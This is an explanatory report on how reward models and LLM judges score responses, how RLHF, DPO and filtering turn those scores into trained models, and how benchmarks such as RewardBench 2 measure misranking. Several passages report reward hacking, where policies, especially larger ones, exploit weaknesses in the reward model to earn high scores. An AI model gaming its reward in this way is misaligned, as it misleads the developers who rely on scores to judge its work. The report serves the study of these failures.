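# How reward models misjudge responses, and what that does to the language models trained on their scores

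## How comparisons become a reward model and then a trained model

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good the response is. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a large language model, only teaches the model to continue text. Developers then use post-training to steer it towards the continuations people want. Much of their data for this stage consists of comparisons, each containing two answers to the same prompt and a judgement that one is better. People can't read the millions of answers a model writes during training, so developers use a reward model to score them instead. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and they use the term misranking for cases where the worse of two responses gets the higher score.

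Suppose the prompt asks whether old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass flows. Response A falsely claims, in three fluent sentences, that glass is a supercooled liquid and that gravity has slowly pulled it down the frame over centuries. Response B correctly says no in one plain sentence, explaining that old panes were uneven when they were made and that glaziers often put the thick edge at the bottom.

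### Fitting scores to comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the pipeline that most later work starts from. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. Next, the contractors ranked sets of 4 to 9 sampled responses for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Ranking K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. A contractor who has heard the story about flowing glass might read the window-pane pair and mark A as chosen.

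To turn such choices into scores, the team needed an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$. The model puts the chance that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means a probability of 0.73, a gap of 2 means 0.88, and a gap of 3 means 0.95.

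Only the gap appears in the formula. Add 5 to the score of every response to the window-pane prompt and no prediction changes, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and neither does a comparison between a score on this prompt and a score on another one. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.)

Fitting the reward model then means choosing its parameters, $\phi$, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising

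$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. Suppose the half-trained reward model scores the true answer B one point above A. The contractor chose A, which the model gave a 0.27 probability of being chosen, so the pair contributes a loss of 1.31. If training reverses the gap, the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the labels and scores, not on which answer is true, and in this case the false answer is labeled as the preferred one.

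One bad label among tens of thousands has little effect, but a habit shared by many labellers can shift the scores. If 70% of them pick the answer that says glass flows whenever it comes up, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the false answer. Labellers also disagree with one another. Those who supplied the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would correspond to about 84% of labellers siding with the majority on each pair, or a score gap of about 1.6.

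The reward model is a modified language model. The team took a fine-tuned GPT-3, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into next-word probabilities, and trained it to output a single number instead. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest language model trained on its scores had 175 billion. Training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

### Training the policy on the score

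*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, lists the current uses of these models: supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which was their original use; supplying the preferences for methods that train directly on pairs; filtering data; and choosing among several responses after training.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

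$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. $D$ is now a set of prompts only. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they drift apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on it. A reward model learns from responses that resemble the starting model's, and its scores become less trustworthy the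 further the policy moves from them. The penalty limits this movement and also stops the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy and trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) doesn't use a value function. It estimates how good a response is relative to a group of responses to the same prompt (*Explorer-Zero*, 2026). If four answers to the window-pane question score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so training makes the answer that scored 2 more likely and the answer that scored 0 less likely. If the answer that scored 2 tells the flowing-glass story, the policy learns to tell that story more often.

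The standard objective for both algorithms includes the penalty, and *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026), a theory paper, still uses this form. But *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) covers five training runs on an NVIDIA model, all without the penalty.

### Training on pairs directly

DPO (direct preference optimization), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the reinforcement learning. It rests on a known fact about the RLHF objective, which is that the best possible policy has a closed form:

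$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is worth a moment on its own account. If the reward model puts A one point above B, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{1/\beta}$. That is a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. So a gap that stood for a 73% preference can turn into near certainty, although real training runs generally stop short of the optimum.

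Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so it cancels. For the policy under training, what is left of the score is

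$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and putting $s_\theta$ into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

$D$ is again a set of preference pairs, and the other symbols keep their meanings. The loss is the same as before, except that $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities replaces the score. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is strongest when the policy ranks the pair opposite to the label.

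The derivation assumes human labels. In practice, the labels often come from a scorer, meaning either a reward model or a language model prompted to act as a judge. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which reward models pick the pairs for DPO. If the scorer puts A above B, A becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one, but the training data doesn't record the size of the gap.

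### Picking and filtering

A scorer can also shape a model by selecting responses, without supplying a training signal itself. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and the scorer keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers can show that response to a user or use it as a training example. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had GLM-5, another developer's model, write several replies to each prompt, and a reward model chose the one that Nemotron would learn to imitate.

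Filtering works on the same principle, but it keeps responses that meet a threshold rather than those that beat other responses. For the same model, NVIDIA had an LLM judge discard science examples with poor formatting or reasoning. It had another LLM judge compare mathematical solutions with reference answers, and kept only the roughly 545,000 judged correct. A false answer that gets through either process becomes an example of how to respond, with no score attached that someone could question at a later stage.

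### Kinds of scorer

So far, this report has described a reward model as a function that maps a response to a number. Developers now freely mix several related methods.

| Kind | What it does with the window-pane pair | What it consists of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model | Returns a number for A and a number for B | A language model with a single-number output, trained on comparisons |
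| Generative reward model | Writes a critique of both responses, then gives scores or a ranking | A language model trained to reach the right verdict |
| LLM judge | Also writes a verdict, with or without a critique | A general-purpose language model and a prompt, with no training as a scorer |
| Process reward model | Scores each step of A's explanation, then each step of B's | A model trained on labels for individual steps |
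| Rule-based checker | Compares a final "yes" or "no" with a stored answer and ignores the explanation | Ordinary code, such as answer matching or unit tests |

The generative kind needs a little more explanation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) splits its output into a critique $c$ and a verdict $l$:

$$P(c, l \mid x, A, B) = P(c \mid x, A, B)\cdot P(l \mid x, A, B, c).$$

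Standard training checks only the verdict, so a critique that praises B for its brevity earns the same reward as one that catches the error about glass, if both choose B. Writing out reasons is meant to lead the model to the considerations that matter for the prompt, but the training doesn't require those reasons to be good.

Process reward models come from mathematics, where someone can mark each step of a solution right or wrong. They give more detailed feedback than a single score for the finished response. But labeling each step is expensive, and it is often unclear what counts as a correct step. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these models work well for reranking responses and guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit doesn't justify the computation they require.

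At the other extreme, rule-based checkers use no learned judgement. They return 1 if the final answer matches or the tests pass, and 0 otherwise. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), they became prominent with the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned to write long chains of thought from such rewards. Training on these rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits questions with a short answer that code can check, which excludes most of what people ask chatbots.

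Rubrics are meant to handle some of the remaining cases. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, such as "states that the panes were uneven from the start". An LLM judge checks each one, and a formula combines the results into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the checker.

### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

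According to published training reports, developers now use code to compute the reward wherever code can check the answer. For other answers, several developers have switched from scalar reward models to generative ones.

DeepSeek went furthest with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dropping scalar reward models altogether for tasks that are hard to verify. On those tasks, the policy grades responses itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. For tasks that are easy to verify, DeepSeek used rules and test cases. It calls the scores from the policy's grading highly robust, but a policy that has learned the false claim that glass flows will presumably give a high score to an answer that repeats it.

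NVIDIA has kept the two roles separate. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the change to generative reward models by arguing that they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer. NVIDIA used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as the reward model. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative model compared every pair of responses to a prompt, which means 120 pairs for a group of 16. The October report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a method that takes less compute. It compares each response with one fixed answer from another company's model and averages the scores across the rubric.

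Changing the scorer has not removed the problem. While training *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's team found that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller. Having the reward model reason before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained, so the team built a bigger reward model.

Scalar models are also still in use. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a blend of rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, which score only the finished response. It reports that the outcome models are less noisy and more efficient to train with than the generative ones, but easier to game. By contrast, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that JetBrains trained only on prompts whose responses code could check, to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

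*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, still ends with classic RLHF against a ready-made scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. This stage comes last so that the policy spends as little time as possible optimising a reward it could learn to game. The developers also chose prompts with the reward model's weaknesses in mind. When they tried a more varied set, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and they found that the reward model had trouble scoring the responses reliably. They ruled out prompts with complex constraints for a similar reason, and settled on 75,815 prompts from an older collection of conversations.

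## How often reward models rank responses wrongly

The Rufus-Air team noticed that its reward model performed poorly on some prompts only after training on them had gone badly. Such weaknesses can be found with less compute by having the reward model score a test set in which the better response to each prompt is already known. Its ranking accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores that response highest. The first benchmark of this kind was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Each prompt had two responses, so random scores would get 50%. Leading models soon came close to the maximum score, which made them hard to tell apart.

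### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people typed into a chatbot and that weren't in any public dataset. Most prompts come with four responses, only one of them correct, and a reward model gets a point if it ranks the correct one first, so random guessing would score 25% on these prompts.

The team needed a different way to establish the right answer in each of the six domains. For Factuality (475 prompts), it collected ordinary answers and answers from models told to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of sets where the two models disagreed.

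For Math (183 prompts), several models answered each question five times, and the majority answer counted as correct. A small language model then judged whether each response matched that answer. Even good models do this unreliably, so the team checked every item by hand. Precise Instruction Following (160 prompts) adds a constraint that code can verify, such as "Answer without the letter u". All four responses come from the same model, so they should differ little in general quality.

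In Safety (450 prompts), the right response declines a request that the other three comply with. GPT-4o graded compliance against written rubrics, and people checked all the examples. The team left out topics where users disagree about what a model should do. In Focus (495 prompts), the wrong responses answer a slightly different question. For example, one prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes the environmental effects. The team checked the method that produced these responses, but not every item.

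In the last domain, Ties (102 prompts), each question has several right answers, so the 25% baseline doesn't apply. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A scorer does well here if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap in scores between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers.

The table gives a selection of the results, in percent.

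| Scorer | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Math | Precise instructions | Ties | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
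| Ai2's own reward model (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 86.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 92.1 | 90.3 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 54.4 | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The leader belongs to the same family as the reward model that Rufus-Air used. It put a wrong response first on about a third of the precise-instruction prompts, more than a fifth of the maths prompts and about 15% of the factual ones. Its high average owes a lot to Safety and Focus, where the wrong responses are wrong in an obvious way. (The paper's introduction puts the leading models below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% on maths, but its own results table has the higher figures above.)

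Training data can change these scores a lot. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, many of them starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that Ai2 had fine-tuned on example answers. The best one trained on a popular collection of preference pairs from Skywork scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on Factuality, while the best one trained on Ai2's own Tulu collection scored 71.3% and 74.3%. The two models fail on different things, which can't be seen from their averages of 66.7 and 63.5.

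Scores from 2026 are hard to compare with the 2025 table because later papers don't always use the whole benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties and sets aside 500 other items for development. Dropping Ties alone changes how models rank. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average in the table would rise from 75.4 to 77.0, and the average for Ai2's own reward model would fall from 76.1 to 73.6.

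A judge can also become less accurate with more training. In *VERA* (2026), a Qwen3-8B judge got 49.6% of held-out Safety items right after several rounds of updates, having lost its earlier advantage on items where the right response was a refusal. Briefly training it on 900 comparisons from other items in the benchmark raised its accuracy to 80.6% when the comparisons were chosen at random, and to 86.9% when they were chosen to target likely errors.

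### Why 90% on pairs is not 90% on fours

Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly. How often will it put the right response above three wrong ones? Take one prompt and the score that the right response received, and let $p$ be the chance that a randomly drawn wrong response scores lower. If the three wrong scores are independent draws from one distribution, the right response beats all of them with probability $p^3$. Averaging over prompts gives

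$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[p^3] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[p] = 0.9.$$

The lower bound holds because the average of cubes is never smaller than the cube of the average. A reward model is at that bound when $p$ is 0.9 on every prompt. If it instead never fails on 80% of prompts and guesses on the other 20%, its pairwise accuracy is still 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but its best-of-4 accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. Errors cluster on hard questions, so real reward models should usually fall between the bounds.

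The same inequality works in reverse. Under these assumptions, the Skywork model's 84.6% on Factuality corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 84.6% and about 94.6%, and its 66.3% on precise instructions corresponds to one between 66.3% and about 87.2%. Those ranges are more suitable than theScores themselves for estimating how many preference pairs the model would mislabel, though responses in a real dataset may be easier or harder to tell apart.

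Models score much lower at picking the best of several responses (best-of-N) than at ranking pairs. On the RMB benchmark, *RM-OPD* (2026) reports 77.7% on pairs and 59.7% on best-of-N for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge. On the benchmark in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the best model on pairs ranks 70.0% of them correctly and picks the right response out of four 49.2% of the time. If its errors were evenly spread, it would rank the right response above all three others only about 34% of the time (0.70 cubed). That is well below its actual score, so its errors are far from evenly spread.

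### What other benchmarks isolate

RewardBench 2 covers many skills at once. Other benchmarks hold some features of the responses fixed to find out what a scorer responds to.

RM-Bench uses 1,327 prompts to test whether reward models can separate substance from style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark's developers made the chat portion by taking a GPT-4o answer as the right response and injecting factual errors into it to make the wrong one. For code and maths, unit tests and known answers determine which response is right. The benchmark also varies presentation, so that sometimes the right response looks more polished and sometimes the wrong one does. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-based reward model that chose the right response 90.8% of the time when style favoured it and 36.3% when style favoured the wrong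 one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

*FastGuide* (2026) describes JudgeBench as pairing two responses from the same model, one of which is objectively correct. A scorer therefore can't do well by recognising which model usually writes better answers.

One half of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) records which responses users preferred on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The other half uses correct and incorrect responses to existing tests such as MATH. Newer judges' scores vary widely on the best-of-K data in this second half. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports scores of 80.9% for Kimi-K3 and 63.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

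RMGAP tests whether a scorer ranks responses by how well they fit the kind of answer a user wants, rather than by correctness. For each of 1,097 items, language models wrote four acceptable responses that differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, they then wrote a prompt that it fits best and two paraphrases of that prompt. Rewording the prompt shouldn't change the ranking, but the Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reward model kept the same order across all three wordings only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, used as a judge that ranks all four responses at once, was equally accurate but kept the same order only 16% of the time, so rewording a prompt could reverse the preference labels it produces.

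The table below shows the Skywork model's scores on all of these benchmarks. The RMGAP figures are from Zhou and Li, and the others are from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

| Benchmark | What makes a response the better one | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2 | It is the only right one of four, in most domains | 78.2 |
| RM-Bench | It lacks a small but decisive error | 82.6 |
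| JudgeBench | It is correct, and the same model wrote both | 73.4 |
| PPE, correctness | It passes an existing test | 75.1 |
| PPE, human preference | A Chatbot Arena user preferred it | 70.6 |
| RMGAP | It fits the style the user wants | 70.0 on pairs, 49.2 on fours |

Unlike the other figures, the human-preference figure can't reach 100%, because people disagree about which response they prefer. Some of the missing 29 points are therefore not errors.

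### The size of an error

Accuracy counts a false answer that outscores the correct one by 0.1 points the same as one that outscores it by 5. That is fair for best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, but not for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap matters too. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy in the last section multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1.1 when the gap is 0.1 points and by 148 when it is 5.

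The standard Bradley–Terry loss does little to discourage big gaps. It keeps falling as the chosen response pulls further ahead, even if the person who labelled the pair thought the two were nearly equal. Afsharrad and colleagues used datasets in which people also recorded the strength of their preference, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Their method cuts the range of possible score gaps into seven intervals, one for each level, and learns where to put the cuts while it learns the scores. If $s$ is the score gap between two responses, and $a$ and $b$ are the cuts on either side of a level, the probability of that level is

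$$P(\text{level}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s).$$

With a label such as "slightly better", the loss rises if the reward model scores the two responses too far apart or scores the worse response higher.

The team trained two versions of a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HelpSteer2, one with each loss, and tested both on the first RewardBench. The number of misranked pairs fell from 433 to 282. The mean error margin, which is the worse response's average lead in those pairs, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The largest errors fell from about 20 points to about 2.5.

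The drop in errors is solid evidence for that one comparison. The drop in margins is harder to interpret, because reward scores have no natural unit. Dividing every score by ten would shrink every margin by 90% without changing any ranking, and a developer could undo the effect on training by also dividing $\beta$ by ten. The new method includes a penalty that keeps the cuts and the scores from growing, so some of the 87% reduction in mean margin probably comes from a smaller scale. Comparing the margins on misranked pairs with the same model's margins on correctly ranked pairs would show how much.

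The method's gains also depend on the setup. Its strongest version had the best RewardBench average in three of the six combinations of starting model and dataset. With Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2, a simpler method that turns preference strength into a fixed probability did better, at 80.7% against 76.8%.

### Are the benchmarks right?

A benchmark can count a correct ranking as an error if its label is wrong, and RewardBench 2 is most vulnerable to this in its Factuality section. The labels there are based on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with spot checks. If both models labeled the myth that glass flows at room temperature as correct, the benchmark would penalize a reward model for preferring the true answer. Dropping the sets on which the two models disagreed removes many bad labels, but presumably also some of the hardest questions.

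The results table gives some reason to doubt the Factuality labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree with each label for the item to be kept, yet it scores only 73.3% on that domain as a judge. The two tasks differed, because the labelling prompt asked specifically about accuracy and some judge scores come from separate ratings in which ties earn only partial credit. Even so, the model apparently failed to reproduce about a quarter of the labels it had helped to make.

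GPT-4o supplied the preferences in the Tulu collection and also did the first sorting for Factuality. The better Factuality scores of Tulu-trained reward models could therefore partly reflect agreement with GPT-4o rather than greater accuracy in judging facts.

The induced errors probably make the domain easier too. Reward models scored lowest on items where Malik and colleagues used only mistakes that models had made without being told to. These are the mistakes that matter for most training data, but they account for fewer than half of the Factuality items, so the score may well overstate how well reward models detect ordinary hallucinations.

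Another problem is metric capture, where developers tune models to a benchmark until its scores stop reflecting general ability. Malik and colleagues suspected this had happened with the first RewardBench. Scores on the old and new versions correlated strongly among reward models they had trained themselves, but less strongly among models from other developers. The weaker correlation may reflect metric capture, but the outside models also differ in many more ways that could explain it.

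QRM-Gemma-2-27B looks like a more extreme case in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. It scores 76.7% on RewardBench 2, level with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, but it gets only 53.4% on pairs from RMB and 52.3% on PPE's human preferences, barely better than chance. Either it does well only on the RewardBench family or something went wrong in the other tests. In both cases, a developer who looked at only one benchmark would have got the wrong impression.

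Malik and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between RewardBench 2 and the other benchmarks. They calculated these over 17 of their own reward models, including three that they had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Almost any sensible benchmark will score these three below the working models, which pushes the correlations up.

### What ranking accuracy predicts

RewardBench 2 scores predict well how reward models perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each question from seven existing tests, covering maths, coding, factual recall and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select one response per question. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain.

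They chose a weak generator on purpose. Stronger models answered so many questions correctly that the reward model often had little to choose between, and results on different tests stopped correlating with one another. So 0.87 applies when good selection has plenty of room to help, and it would likely be lower for a strong model on the same questions.

The team also used 17 reward models for PPO training, starting each run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Training the same model with DPO raised the average to 60.3. The PPO figures below are from the best checkpoint of each run.

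| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine from the Tulu line, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the Tulu line, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu line, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

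In the first group, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the trained policy. The reward model with the lowest ranking accuracy of the nine produced a policy that scored 60.2, compared with 59.8 for the reward model with the highest. Accuracy affected the policy only when it was very low, up to some modest level.

In the last group, the reward model with the highest accuracy of all 17 also made the best choices in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training didn't collapse, but it produced almost none of the usual gain. The gap remained when the team tried a weaker KL penalty. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 are closely related, since both descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their post-training. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model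 to their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the model itself.

That advice rests on three reward models and one policy, and a later experiment complicates it. Wang and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against three reward models built on Llama 3. All three raised its score on MT-Bench, a chat test, from 59.4 to between 71.5 and 74.8. A policy can evidently improve on some measures despite a mismatch in lineage, and chat quality may be easier to improve this way than the skills in Ai2's nine tasks. Benchmark accuracy was again a poor guide to the order of the gains, though. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the three but produced the smallest gain.

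## Why hard questions are misjudged

On the maths prompts in RewardBench 2, even the leading reward model ranked a wrong solution first more than a fifth of the time. A scorer without a reference solution can either look for a false step in the reasoning or solve the problem itself and compare results. It can miss a false step that looks reasonable, and the problem may be too hard for it to solve. LLM judges write out their reasoning, so researchers can see where it goes wrong.

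### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

A judge that approves everything never turns down a correct answer, so one accuracy figure can mislead. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured two rates instead. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

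$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}), \qquad \text{TNR} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

Their average, called balanced accuracy, is 0.5 for a judge that approves everything or flips a coin.

The team gave fifteen models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 up to GPT-4o, 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 language-reasoning problems. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the team measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all fifteen. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all fifteen without seeing a reference solution. Where possible, half the answers in the sample were correct.

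In all three subjects and every model family, judges accepted fewer of the correct answers as problems got harder. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges rejected.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, rejected a correct answer to one of the hardest maths problems, on which the models' average success rate was 7.5%. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and two of them have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, got it right in the sampled answer. GPT-4o's reasoning correctly identified six balls and two favourable choices, but then counted only one specific ball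 as favourable and gave the answer as 1/5, although one ball in six would be 1/6. It marked 1/3 as incorrect.

To see how common this is, the team had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-4o's judgements for mistakes in solving the problem. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. These mistakes are therefore a major cause, but more than half of the false rejections remain unexplained.

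A simple model shows how far a judge can get by solving and matching alone. Suppose it solves the problem correctly with probability $q$ and accepts only answers that match its own. When judge and solver are both wrong, let $m$ be the chance that they give the same wrong answer. Then

$$\text{TPR} = q, \qquad \text{TNR} = 1 - (1-q)\,m.$$

Harder problems lower $q$, and TPR falls with it. TNR also depends on $m$. With three answer options and independent errors, $m$ is 1/2, so a judge that always picks a wrong option accepts no correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why judges fell below 0.5 on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

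Wrong answers to open-ended maths questions can differ in so many ways that $m$ should be small, so a judge that relied on matching would reject nearly all of them. Real judges accept many more wrong answers than that, so they must often be following the solver's argument and finding nothing wrong with it.

### Better solvers make less visible mistakes

How many errors a judge catches depends heavily on which model made them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison includes only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. GPT-4.1-mini checked wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing conclusions, and found fewer as solvers got stronger. A strong solver is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently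 from there.

This way of selecting problems includes every problem whose answer key is wrong, and on those problems a strong solver's "wrong" answer may well be right. This could account for some of the drop, but probably not all 51 points.

Suppose half of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 74% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17%, that figure falls to 52%, barely better than the 50% it would get by accepting every answer. In reinforcement learning, the solver is the model being trained, so successful training makes its answers harder to judge.

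A stronger judge helps most reliably on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rises steadily with the judge's own ability to solve them. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levels off at about 0.65. In one band of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged equally well. The link between solving and judging is less consistent on easy problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest ones, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1, so a model that can solve a problem may still miss a mistake in another solution to it.

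### Newer judges on harder material

All fifteen of these models are older than the strongest models of 2026. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training marked the errors in each proof and separated fatal ones from slips that a small correction would fix. A proof problem usually states its conclusion in advance, so a judge has to find any errors in the reasoning and can't just compare final answers.

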